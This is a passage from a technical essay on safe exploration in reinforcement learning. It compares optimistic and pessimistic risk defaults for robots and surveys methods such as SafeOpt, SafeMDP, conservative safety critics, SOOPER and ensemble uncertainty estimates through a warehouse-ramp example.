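The guarantee also requires the algorithm to recognise its current state, observe the reward it receives and have Rmax in advance, although Brafman and Tennenholtz think the last condition could be dropped. The important condition for safety is that the robot can return to a state it has left. They describe a learner in a state with one good action, where any other action leads somewhere much worse. Without prior knowledge, the learner can't identify the good action until it has tried the others, so it needs to return to that state many times. They therefore consider their results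 interesting mainly for environments in which every state is reachable from every other.

Without that property, the guarantee may be empty. Brafman and Tennenholtz score a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. If one state is a wrecked robot that earns 0 forever, the best possible score is 0, so even a robot that wrecks itself in the first minute meets the guarantee.

The invented destination makes matters worse for a robot that people can repair. Suppose driving up the ramp gives a reward of 0 and tips the robot over. After the first fall, the model contains the 0 but still predicts a reward of 1 on each of the following steps. With a T of 10, the predicted average reward is 0.9 for the ramp and 0.4 for the aisle, so the robot drives up the ramp again each time someone sets it upright, until it has made m attempts.

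### Why a starting value does not last in a network

Unlike a table, a network does not keep its starting values in unvisited states. Rashid and colleagues showed this for optimistic values. They set the final-layer bias of ten small networks to 3, which made the initial outputs high everywhere, and then trained the networks on a simple regression task. After training, the networks' predictions away from the training points differed widely, and many were no longer high.

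Their remedy takes the optimism out of the network and adds it afterwards:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M

N(s, a) is the number of times the system has taken action a in state s. C sets the size of the bonus for an untried action, and M sets how fast the bonus shrinks with visits. If the reward per step is at most 1, a C of 1/(1 − γ) is enough to make every untried action look at least as good as it can be. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, C is 10. If M is 2, the bonus is then 10 before the first visit, 2.5 after one and 0.1 after nine, regardless of how the network changes.

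The system uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to compute training targets. Choosing actions with Q⁺ makes it try new actions in its current state. Using Q⁺ in the targets also makes it return to states where it has left actions untried, because the high value of those actions spreads back to the steps leading there. For the table version, Rashid and colleagues prove that the total reward lost to exploration grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

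They compared the method with others on three tasks where reward is rare. On a chain of 100 states, a high final-layer bias helped considerably. In a maze given to the network as an image, the bias had very little effect, and the system reached the goal only with the count bonus. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the system with the bonus reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, significantly more than the other methods.

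The bonus depends on a count, which is hard to keep when no two camera images are identical. Rashid and colleagues grouped similar images and counted how often each group appeared. If a grey ramp is grouped with a grey floor, the ramp's count is already in the thousands and its bonus is close to zero.

A more common technique gives the system an extra reward for reaching rarely visited states. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a reward arrives only after a visit, so it encourages only repeat visits. They instead train several networks to imitate fixed random ones, and add the largest imitation error to an action's value. The error tends to be large where there has been no training. Learned bonuses can decay just as learned values do, though. The network in *Flipping Coins to Estimate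 Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tended to give a bonus near 0 to states very different from its training data, where the bonus should have been highest. Adding the output of a frozen random network raised the bonus in those states.

A network that starts out predicting high risk loses its starting value in the same way. Suppose engineers set a risk estimator's final bias to 2.2, so that before training it predicts a risk of about 0.90 for every state. They then train it on data in which one state in 100 leads to failure. Training lowers the bias to fit the safe states, which also lowers the prediction for the ramp. If nothing else changed, the prediction would settle at 0.01, the best constant for those data. So engineers can't rely on initialisation to secure either a cautious or an optimistic default. Rashid and colleagues' formula would work for risk too,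 with C set to 1, but they tested it only on reward.

### Robots that treat unmapped ground as free

Robot navigation has the longest practical record of optimism about unknown places. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (Koenig and Smirnov, 1997) describes the technique. The robot treats terrain as clear unless it has information to the contrary, plans the shortest path to its goal, and replans when it detects an obstacle in the way.

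Stentz and Hebert (1994), in *A Complete Navigation System for Goal Acquisition in Unknown Environments*, applied this assumption to a converted military truck. The truck's map was a grid of one-metre cells, all initially marked as traversable. A laser scanned the ground ahead for steep patches and sudden changes of height, and the system marked cells with obstacles as blocked. A planner called D* then repaired the route by changing only the parts that the new obstacles affected. On a map of a million cells, this was over 200 times faster than planning from scratch. A separate module steered around nearby obstacles, and its recommendations counted nine times as much as the planner's.

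In one trial the goal lay behind a large plateau on a slag heap. The truck drove into a dead end, scanned its edges, came out, tried what looked like gaps in a bank of earth, and finally found an access road to the goal. It covered 1,410 metres. People took over the steering six times, three times to back the truck out because the software could not yet drive in reverse, and three times to avoid water or mud, which the laser could hardly detect.

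Optimism also led to detours. In a simulated field of obstacles, the robot's route was nearly twice as long as the best route for a robot with a complete map. Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey (2003) proved in *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain* that, even in the worst case, the distance exceeds the best achievable by at most a factor proportional to the square root of the number of locations. These bounds apply to distance travelled and assume that the robot detects every obstacle before hitting it.

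That assumption explains much of the method's success. The truck drove at about 2 metres per second, and its laser could detect a 30-centimetre object 10 metres away, which left about five seconds to steer. The plan treated unmapped cells as free, but the laser had normally examined them by the time the wheels got there, so optimistic errors were corrected before they caused a crash. For mud and water, the laser readings were wrong, and a person had to correct them.

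Drones have less margin for error. In *Safe Local Exploration for Replanning in Cluttered Unknown Environments for Micro-Aerial Vehicles*, Oleynikova, Taylor and colleagues (2017) warn that a drone that treats unseen space as free may fly straight up into the tree canopy, because its cameras often can't see what is directly above it. Their flight controller treats unseen space as occupied. But the drone never observes the space it starts in, so the controller would have treated it as stuck inside an obstacle. They had to mark a small region around the starting position as free by hand.

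They also tested ways of choosing a new intermediate goal when this cautious controller got stuck. In small, dense simulated forests, a route planner that treated the unknown as free did worst because it tended to propose the same impassable route repeatedly. The controller would not enter the unseen space, so the planner received no new information that would change the route. In a longer run through a sparser forest, however, the optimistic planner was one of only two methods to reach the goal.

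More recent drones plan one path that treats unknown space as safe and another that avoids it. *FASTER* (2019) lets the planned path run through unknown space, but the drone always has a second path ready that stays in space it has seen to be free. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a small drone that flew at more than 20 metres per second and failed 35.9 times less often than the methods it was compared with. According to HKU Bulletin's *With Flying Colours*, the drone computes both paths every tenth of a second and can detect obstacles up to 70 metres away, which is 3.5 seconds of flight at 20 metres per second. The drone can fly this fast because its first path treats unknown space as safe, and it relies on the second path to avoid collisions if that assumption is wrong.

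### What a visit has to provide

The claim that visits correct optimistic errors assumes that a visit reveals the outcome. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a case where it doesn't. A robot in a corridor can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. Both coins start with the same high estimate. The robot goes to the nearer one, sees no reward and has no reason to revise the estimate, so it goes there again. It never presses the button, because it knows the penalty and estimates no benefit. Likewise, if a ramp cracked fragile loads without triggering a sensor, a robot would have no reason to lower its good estimate of the ramp.

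Parisi and colleagues solve the problem by having the robot take the action it has tried least, whatever that action's estimated value. This guarantees that the robot eventually learns the best policy, but it also makes the robot try every action repeatedly, including any that damage it.

Even with perfect sensors, a visit is less informative about risk than about reward. One drive over a ramp is enough to show that it gives a reward of 0.1, but if the ramp causes a failure on one drive in ten, the first drive will probably go well and leave the estimated risk at its default of 0. The filter would let the robot through every time until the first failure, which comes on the tenth drive on average. That failure corrects the estimate, but the filter was meant to prevent it. If the ramp leads through states the robot already knows are dangerous, however, such as a steep tilt it has met elsewhere,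 the recursion raises the ramp's estimated risk before anything goes wrong.

The correction can also overshoot. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single failure raises the estimate from 0 to 0.1, which is above the threshold of 0.05, so the filter closes the ramp. If the true risk was only one in 1,000, the estimate will stay too high because the robot no longer drives there. Starting with an optimistic estimate can therefore lead to the same kind of permanent error that optimism was meant to avoid.

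The robot must also survive the visit. MIT's teaching notes *Reinforcement learning* call it reasonable to ignore losses during learning if the robot learns in simulation or somewhere safe, such as a robot factory where it can't hurt itself too badly. There, a failure only requires a reset, so it is right to compare 0.6 once with 0.4 on every trip. If a failure destroys the robot or injures someone, there are no later trips to make up for the loss.

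Treating new states as safe is risky even when most of them are harmless. If 1 in 100 is fatal, a robot that enters every new state it meets has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first 100 and a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300. Researchers have proved a broader result, that a learner without outside help cannot in general count on avoiding catastrophe.

### Optimism for reward only

A defender of optimism can reply that these objections concern risk, and that a designer can use different defaults for reward and risk. The robot could assume that the ramp gives the maximum reward and also that it is dangerous. SOOPER, for example, combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost.

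This requires two separate estimates, like those Geibel and Wysotzki argued for. R-max has only one number for each outcome. If the designer expresses a fall as a large negative reward, assuming the maximum reward for an untried action also means assuming the action won't cause a fall.

With separate estimates of reward and risk, optimism about reward still leads the robot to explore the actions that the risk estimator passes. It will try a new lane in a familiar aisle if the lane has been shown to be safe. But the ramp has an estimated reward of 1 and an estimated risk of 1, so the robot's policy proposes it on every trip and the filter rejects it every time, much as the cautious drone controller kept rejecting the same optimistic route. The robot therefore never gets data about the ramp, which was the original complaint about blocking unknown states.

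The truck and the fast drones avoid this deadlock because they can inspect a place before entering it. A laser can detect a tree in the way, but it doesn't show whether a loaded robot will tip over on a wet ramp.

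## The case for treating the unknown as dangerous until shown otherwise

The argument for a pessimistic default is that an estimator's mistakes are harder to correct when it underestimates risk than when it overestimates it. Suppose a robot has never driven on a wet ramp, so its first drive is also the first test of whether the ramp is safe. If the estimator assigns a low risk to a dangerous ramp, the robot may tip over and cause irreversible damage or injury. If it assigns a high risk to a harmless ramp, the robot takes a longer route, and the engineers can still open the ramp later.

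How much this difference matters depends on what the robot can already do. Suppose it has 10,000 trips left and earns 0.4 per trip in the aisle. A ramp that earns 0.41 per trip would add 100 in total, while a wreck on the first drive would lose 4,000. The ramp is worth trying only if the chance of a wreck is below 100/4,100, or about 2.4 per cent. If the ramp earns 0.8 per trip, the possible gain is also 4,000, and the ramp is worth trying if the chance of a wreck is below 50 per cent. So pessimism is easiest to defend when the robot has a working alternative and the new state offers only a small improvement.

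The case for treating an unknown ramp as dangerous is stronger if someone can inspect it later. Waiting 1,000 trips loses 10 for the first ramp and 400 for the second, far less than the 4,000 at stake. If a person could get hurt, this calculation should not be used at all, for the reason Geibel and Wysotzki gave when they refused to weigh an explosion against a chemical plant's yield.

### A table filled with ones

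If every entry in the risk table starts at 1, the robot stays off the ramp, but it also stays out of every level aisle, because at the start it has no records of those either. Someone has to drive the robot by hand first, or the engineers have to mark some states as safe.

Even clean drives may not lower entries that start at 1. In a circular aisle where nothing ever goes wrong, the recursion sets the risk of each step to the discount times the risk of the next. With a discount of 1, every update replaces a 1 with a 1, however many clean laps there are. For the entries to fall at that discount, trips have to end somewhere with a fixed risk of 0, such as a charging dock, so that the 0 can spread backwards. With a discount of 0.7 and a learning rate of 1, each lap multiplies the entries by about 0.7, so all of them are below 0.05 after nine laps. The 95 per cent upper bound requires 59 clean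 drives, far more than nine, because the discount lowers the entries whether or not nine laps are good evidence of safety.

The ramp's estimated risk of 1 also spreads back to the floor in front of it, so the filter may block the robot from that floor too. But the floor's high estimate assumes that the robot will drive up the ramp, which the filter would never allow. If the engineers compute the recursion for the policy and the filter together, the only action left at the ramp is to turn round, so the floor gets only the low risk of turning round.

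In a neural network, a worst-case starting value lasts no longer than an optimistic one, because training overwrites both. A pessimistic estimator that generalises between states therefore needs a source of pessimism that persists through training, such as an explicit upper bound or a loss that pushes the estimated risk up.

### Growing a safe set from a known start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses an explicit bound. SafeOpt has to find a good option by trial while keeping every trial within a safety limit. One intended use was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern can hurt the patient.

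It starts from a seed, a set of options that people already know to be safe. After each trial, a Gaussian process gives a prediction and a standard deviation for the safety measure at every option. The algorithm turns these into an upper bound on risk, the prediction plus √β standard deviations, where β sets how cautious the bound is. It then certifies a new option s′ if some certified option s satisfies

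u(s) + L × d(s, s′) ≤ h

Here u(s) is the upper bound at s, d is the distance between the two options, h is the limit, and L is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance. (Sui and colleagues use a measure that must stay high, so their version has a lower bound and a minus sign.)

Suppose the warehouse robot tips over at a body tilt of 15 degrees, and the engineers set the limit at 12. They assume that each extra degree of slope adds at most 1.5 degrees of tilt. The building has ramps of 6, 8 and 10 degrees, and the seed is the level floor.

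| Surface driven | Upper bound on tilt | Steepest slope this certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Level floor | 2.0° | 6.7° |
| 6° ramp | 7.5° | 9.0° |
| 8° ramp | 9.7° | 9.5° |

Drives on the level floor are enough to certify the 6-degree ramp, and drives on that ramp are enough to certify the 8-degree one. The 10-degree ramp stays closed whether or not it is safe. A 9-degree ramp with an upper bound of 10.4 would have been enough to open it, but the building doesn't have one.

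This works only if the robot can measure how close it came to failing, for example by how far it tilted. A record of only "fell" or "did not fall" would give the algorithm little to extrapolate from.

The method also makes two smoothness assumptions. The risk must not change faster than L allows. It also must not vary more sharply than the Gaussian process's kernel permits, which the proof expresses as a known limit B on a measure of the function's complexity. A patch of oil halfway up the ramp would violate both assumptions because the risk would change abruptly at its edge. Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without such assumptions.

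SafeOpt deliberately tries to expand the set of options it has certified as safe. It identifies expanders, which are certified options where a result as good as the model still allows would certify something new. Among these and the options that might be the best, it tries the one with the widest uncertainty. The algorithm therefore uses pessimistic estimates to decide which options are safe to try, and optimistic estimates to decide which of them could expand the safe set.

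Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability 1 − δ, the algorithm never makes an unsafe trial and, after a finite number of trials, comes close to the best option reachable from the seed. It will not find any better option that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

"Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes" compares SafeOpt with a variant that certifies options as safe in the same way but always tries the most promising one. On random functions, the variant sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre options at the edge of the safe set, where a test could have shown that more options were safe. In a film recommendation test, where a safe film was one that the user rated at least average, an algorithm without a safety rule suggested a disliked film on its fourth try for one user. SafeOpt very rarely suggested unsafe films.

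### Adding a way back

SafeOpt can try any certified option at any time, but a robot has to drive to a new place and get out again. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds two conditions for this. The robot must be able to reach a new state in one step from a state already certified as safe, and it must be able to return through certified states. A ramp that a loaded robot can descend but not climb might pass the tilt test, but it fails the second condition.

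Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the robot knows where each action leads and has to learn only whether the action is safe. Under the same smoothness assumptions, they prove that, with high probability, the robot explores everything it can safely reach and never enters an unsafe state.

The algorithm was tested in simulation on a map of a real 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. The rover could manage slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm limited it to 25. In 525 iterations it explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area, while a version that didn't look for expanders stayed safe too but explored only a small part of it. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety condition, it crossed the crater's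 edge and attempted an unsafe move.

For the rover, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives a bound of 1.4 standard deviations, instead of using the value from the proof. The proof sets β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where t counts the trials and γ measures how much they can reveal about the function. Even if γ is only 1, a δ of 0.05 gives a bound of about 90 standard deviations on the first trial, so hardly any state would ever pass. With β at 2, a state whose bound lies exactly at the limit has about an 8 per cent chance of being over it, according to the model. Turchetta and colleagues accept this as a guarantee per step, not for the whole run, and the five-degree margin on the slope gives some extra protection.

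### Conservative safety critics

Methods like these are hard to scale to camera images or robots with many joints. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried to get a similar caution out of a neural network. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the estimated reward of actions missing from the data, and reversed its sign so that it raises the estimated risk. The critic minimises

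α × ( −E[Q(s, a_π)] + E[Q(s, a_D)] ) + ½ E[(Q(s, a_D) − y)²]

In every term, s is a recorded state, a_π is an action from the current policy, a_D is the recorded action, and y is the usual training target from the recursion. The first term has a minus sign, so minimising it raises the estimated risk of the current policy's actions. The second lowers the estimated risk of the recorded actions, and the third keeps the estimates consistent with the recorded outcomes. The weight α sets the strength of the first two terms.

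For a table with a fixed target, setting the derivative to zero gives the result exactly:

Q(s, a) = y + α × (π(a|s)/d(a|s) − 1)

π(a|s) is the share of the time the policy picks the action in that state, and d(a|s) is its share in the records. Suppose the robot drove up from the foot of the ramp on one visit in 100 and turned round on the others, and the new policy proposes driving up half the time. With an α of 0.01, the critic adds 0.49 to the risk of driving up and subtracts 0.005 from the risk of turning round. If the records contain no drive up at all, the squared error has nothing to hold the estimate down, and the first term pushes it up without limit.

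The formula also makes the critic underestimate the risk of any action that is more common in the records than in the policy. With the α of 0.5 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, a critic stored as a table would subtract 0.25 from the risk of turning round, so it would estimate a true risk of 0.2 as −0.05. A network evidently doesn't follow the formula this closely, since they got nearly the same performance with an α of 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

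The training objective includes only states the robot has visited. The critic learns a high risk for driving up from the foot of the ramp, which the robot has never tried, because the robot has been at the foot. It learns nothing about the states on the ramp itself. A table would keep its starting values for those states, and a network's estimates would depend on weights fitted to other states. If somebody sets the robot down halfway up, or moves it to a building where the docking bay slopes, every action starts from a state that was not in the training data. The method assigns high risk to unfamiliar actions in familiar states. This helps as long as the robot can reach unfamiliar states only by taking such an action and the policy proposes that action during training.

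Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the critic in five simulated domains:

- a point-shaped agent in a maze with traps
- a car avoiding traps
- a robot arm pushing an upright block without toppling it
- the same arm keeping a block inside a boundary
- a four-legged robot walking without falling

The critic reduced failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and the systems performed their tasks about as well or better. One of those earlier methods, which used an ensemble of 20 critics, also got close to zero failures eventually, but took longer.

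Quite a few failures remained even when the permitted failure rate was zero. The critic learns about danger only from a signal that a failure has happened, so it must be trained on some failures before it can predict any. The average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes.

Too much pessimism can bring the robot to a halt. The system draws actions from the policy until one has an estimated risk below the threshold, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that a critic that greatly overestimates risk would reject them all. If none of 100 draws qualifies, their system therefore takes the action with the lowest estimate. This keeps the robot moving, but the safety guarantee doesn't hold for those steps, which are most common early in training.

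### Inventing unfamiliar states to train on

A critic can learn to assign high risk to never-visited states if it is given examples of them. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) generates such examples for systems that learn from a fixed set of records. Its method, FASP, scores each recorded step by the worst cost that follows within a set number of steps. A generative network then learns to produce state-action pairs that match a requested score and remaining cost. To get unfamiliar pairs, the researchers request values just outside the recorded range and keep the pairs that the network reconstructs badly. A classifier picks out additional pairs that are likely to be unsafe.

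The cost critic minimises its usual error subject to a constraint:

E[Q(s, a)] ≥ ε, averaged over the generated unsafe and OOD pairs

Unlike the 2020 objective, this one includes states the robot never visited. A second critic, which estimates reward, has to keep its estimates for the same state-action pairs low.

How well this protects the robot on the ramp depends on the generator. The generator learned from level aisles, so it probably produces distorted aisles, and the critic learns to assign high risk to those. Tao and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty raises the estimates for the generated pairs above ε, but their proof assumes that every such pair has a positive frequency in the records, and pairs with never-visited states have a frequency of zero.

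FASP kept the cost within the limit on all nine simulated control tasks. With costs scaled so that the limit is 1, FASP had an average cost of 0.08 and an average reward of 0.72, compared with 0.25 and 0.48 for the next safest method. Only two of the ten other methods had higher average rewards (0.74 and 0.76), and their average costs (1.11 and 8.35) were over the limit. In a driving simulator, FASP still met the limit with a quarter of the training data. The researchers did not test FASP without the generated OOD pairs, so it is unclear how much those pairs contributed.

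### A cautious policy to fall back on

A safety rule that blocks an action must also specify what the robot does instead. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which starts with a policy that is safe but not very good at the task. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator or from old records. A second policy explores, and the cautious one takes over when exploring could become too dangerous.

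To decide when that is, SOOPER uses a world model made of several networks. It predicts the cost of taking the proposed action and following the cautious policy from then on, and adds a penalty wherever the networks disagree:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ × (c + λσ) ]

c is the cost at each step, σ is the disagreement, and λ is the degree of pessimism. The explorer may act only if the cost so far plus this estimate stays under a budget for the whole episode.

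Suppose the budget is 1 and the robot has already used 0.3. The model predicts that a new lane in a familiar aisle will use another 0.2, and the penalty is 0.05. The total is 0.55, so the explorer keeps control. The prediction for the ramp is also 0.2, but the networks disagree and the penalty is 0.8. The total is 1.3, so the cautious policy takes over and turns the robot round. Once drives on gentler slopes have brought the ramp's penalty below 0.5, the explorer may try it.

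The exploring policy trains inside the world model, where a crash does no damage. It is optimistic because it gets a bonus for going where the networks disagree. But a simulated trip ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the exploring policy then receives only the reward that the cautious policy would be expected to earn. It therefore can gain little by proposing the closed ramp on every trip, as the robot in the previous section did, and can gain more from uncertain places that the safety check lets it enter. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the costs stayed high on two of the tasks.

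Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof requires smooth dynamics with known limits, a world model with correct error bars, and a safe fallback policy. It covers total expected cost, but they leave guarantees about particular dangerous states to future work.

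In five simulated tasks with altered physics, SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training and performed at least as well as any other method that did so. It was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended up with about twice the reward of its cautious policy without exceeding the limit. In a simulated pole-balancing task, raising λ kept the cost down more reliably but reduced performance.

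### An avoided state produces no data

The main objection to pessimism is that it can prevent the collection of data that would correct it. Suppose the true risk on the ramp is one in 1,000 but the table lists it as 1. The filter blocks every drive there, so there is never a safe drive to show that the estimate is too high. The accident log doesn't reveal the mistake either, whereas an optimistic mistake leads to a failure that someone will notice. A filter that has needlessly closed a hundred harmless ramps has the same record of zero failures as one that has correctly closed a single dangerous ramp.

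The cost can be large. Tao and colleagues varied the score above which FASP treats a recorded step as unsafe. A lower threshold makes the system more cautious. These are the results for a simulated four-legged robot that has to run without breaking a speed limit, on the same scale where a cost of 1 is the limit:

| Threshold | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.21 | 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
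| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.50 makes the robot safe but loses about a third of the reward. Going lower removes the remaining cost, which was already far below the limit, but the robot loses half of its remaining reward and then all of it.

Extreme pessimism can also make a system less safe. In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested a learner that values each action by the worst result that could follow. On a simulated walk along a cliff, where the learner sometimes took a random step, it did worse than ordinary Q-learning, and he concluded that this much pessimism did more harm than good. Similarly, if a warehouse robot's wheel can slip anywhere, the worst result of every manoeuvre is a fall, so the estimator gives every manoeuvre a risk of 1 and can't distinguish careful driving from reckless driving. Gaskett proposed a milder method that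 mixes the best and worst possible next values, with an adjustable weight on the worst.

A robot that wrongly treats a safe state as dangerous loses only an opportunity, provided it has something safe to do instead. SafeMDP provides that alternative through its initial set of safe states and its return paths, and SOOPER does so through its cautious policy. The 2020 critic has neither. When it rejects every action, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even though all the estimates may be wrong.

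Defenders of pessimism can fairly reply that it need not confirm itself, because a robot can learn about a closed state by collecting evidence at the boundary. Drives on the 6-degree ramp provided enough evidence to open the 8-degree one without any risky trips. The Mars simulation also supports this. Both versions of the rover were equally strict about where they could go, but the one that deliberately tested the edge of its safe area explored far more of it. This evidence suggests that pessimism confirms itself mostly in systems that block unknown states and then don't try to learn about them.

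The reply works only where danger increases gradually and the robot can measure it on the way. If a loose joint tips one load in 50 with no unusual tilt beforehand, successful drives on gentler ramps will not reveal the danger, and the algorithm may wrongly certify the ramp as safe. The reply also fails for safe places that have no safe neighbours. The 10-degree ramp will stay closed until someone tests it by hand and adds it to the seed, however long the robot practises on the other two.

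## Estimating ignorance and adding it to the risk

A fixed default gives every state without data the same risk, whether the designer picks 0 or 1. A new ramp that resembles twenty the robot has already driven gets the same number as a wet ramp twice as steep. Many researchers therefore have the estimator report its best guess plus a margin that grows with epistemic uncertainty instead. The margin should be small for the first ramp and large for the second. SafeOpt takes its margin from the standard deviation of a Gaussian process. An ordinary neural network returns only one number, so engineers usually train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ.

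### Two rules and five predictions

Suppose engineers train five risk estimators on the robot's records, and the estimators predict risks of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.12 for the ramp. The mean is 0.04, so a filter that used only the mean would let the robot drive.

One common rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

risk = mean + β × standard deviation

The standard deviation of the five predictions is 0.04, so a β of 1 gives a risk estimate of 0.08 and a β of 2 gives 0.12. Any β above about 0.25 blocks the ramp. The other common rule takes the highest of the five predictions, which is also 0.12. On a familiar aisle, where the five networks predict 0.009, 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.011, neither rule changes the estimate much.

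| State | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar aisle | 0.010 | 0.0006 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Ramp | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.121 | 0.120 |

The two rules give similar results here partly because there are only five networks. Among n predictions, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so with five networks and a β of 2, the first rule's estimate is never below the maximum. With 20 networks, the maximum can be up to 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. Adding a network can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the second rule becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. The first rule lets engineers set the strictness directly, but it can return a risk above 1.

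Either rule can also protect against a policy that searches for the lowest estimate. In the earlier example of 20 dangerous untried actions, a filter with one critic had an 88 per cent chance of passing at least one. If the filter instead uses the maximum over five critics with independent errors, a dangerous action passes only if all five underestimate its risk. If each critic does so 10 per cent of the time, all five do so once in 100,000 cases, and the chance that any of the 20 actions passes is about one in 5,000. If the five critics make the same errors, the chance is 88 per cent again.

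### Separating ignorance from chance

The margin should reflect only epistemic uncertainty. The law of total variance separates this from aleatoric uncertainty. Let Y be 1 if a drive ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the risk that one of the networks predicts. Then

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where the average and the variance on the right run over the networks. The first term is the aleatoric part, the variance that would remain if a network's prediction were exactly right. The second is the epistemic part, which comes from the differences between networks.

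For the ramp, the aleatoric part is 0.0368 and the epistemic part is 0.0016, for a total of 0.0384. A worn joint in the floor has caused a failure on 4 per cent of several thousand drives, so all five networks predict 0.04. Its epistemic part is 0 and its aleatoric part is 0.0384. The totals are the same because, for an outcome with only two possible values, the total variance depends only on the mean prediction.

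A margin based on the total variance would therefore be the same for the ramp and the joint, and far too large for both. The square root of 0.0384 is 0.196, and adding twice that to the mean gives 0.43. Even a familiar aisle with a known risk of 0.01 would score 0.21, so the filter would block the whole warehouse.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the same confusion with a coin. After many flips, half of them heads, a person's belief about the chance of heads concentrates near 0.5. But distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the whole spread of outcomes, so the network puts half its weight on 0 (tails) and half on 1 (heads). That spread reflects the coin's randomness, so it stays wide however many flips the network has seen.

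### Where the disagreement comes from

The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights and usually see the data in a different order. Engineers may also train each one on a different random sample of the records, a technique called bootstrapping. Training pushes all the networks towards the same answers where there are data, but not elsewhere. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors of unfamiliar states, notes that such networks often disagree more where training data are scarce, but recommends treating disagreement only as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty.

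Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread from a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version also does this when the network makes predictions. Engineers run the same input through the network, say, 50 times and use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. This avoids training several networks, but Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change the spread. Sixty identical sets of drives would give the same spread as one set, although the upper bound on the robot's risk should be much lower with sixty.

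Neither technique compares a new input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates networks that replace slow engineering simulations, concludes that engineers have to test whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs.

Random prior functions are meant to make it rise. Osband and colleagues give each member of the ensemble a second network with random weights that never change, and add the two outputs together:

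prediction = f(x) + p(x)

Here p is the frozen network and f is the trainable one, which training adjusts until their sum fits the data. Suppose the measured risk in the aisle is 0.01. In one member, the frozen network outputs 0.30 there, so the trainable network learns to output −0.29. On the ramp, the frozen network outputs 0.55, and if the trainable network still outputs −0.29, the sum is 0.26. In another member, the frozen network outputs 0.10 in the aisle and 0.14 on the ramp. If its trainable network outputs −0.09 in both places, the sums are 0.01 and 0.05, so the two members agree in the aisle but differ on the ramp. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that the procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of answers given the prior and the data.

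In a safety critic, the disagreement also has to spread back to earlier steps. Suppose the policy always drives up the ramp, the discount is 1, and five critics give the ramp the five risks above. If each critic trains on its own prediction, the last step of the aisle gets the same five values, from 0.01 to 0.12. If all five train on their average, they all learn a risk of 0.04 for that step, so the uncertainty disappears one step before the ramp. Osband and colleagues therefore train each network only on its own targets.

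### Cautious adaptation in 2020

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, applied an ensemble to risk in a system called CARL. It first practises in varied simulated environments where catastrophes do no harm, and then has to adapt to a new one where they do. Its networks predict both the next state and the chance that this state is catastrophic. For each planned sequence of actions A, CARL computes

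score = R(A) − λ × g(A)

R(A) is the predicted reward and λ sets the degree of caution. At each step of the plan, CARL calculates the share of networks whose predicted chance of catastrophe exceeds a cutoff, and g(A) is the sum of these shares. With a cutoff of 0.05, one of the five networks above would exceed it for the ramp, which adds 0.2 to g. This rule lies between the mean and the maximum, because a single network above the cutoff raises g, but only by a fifth as much as all five would.

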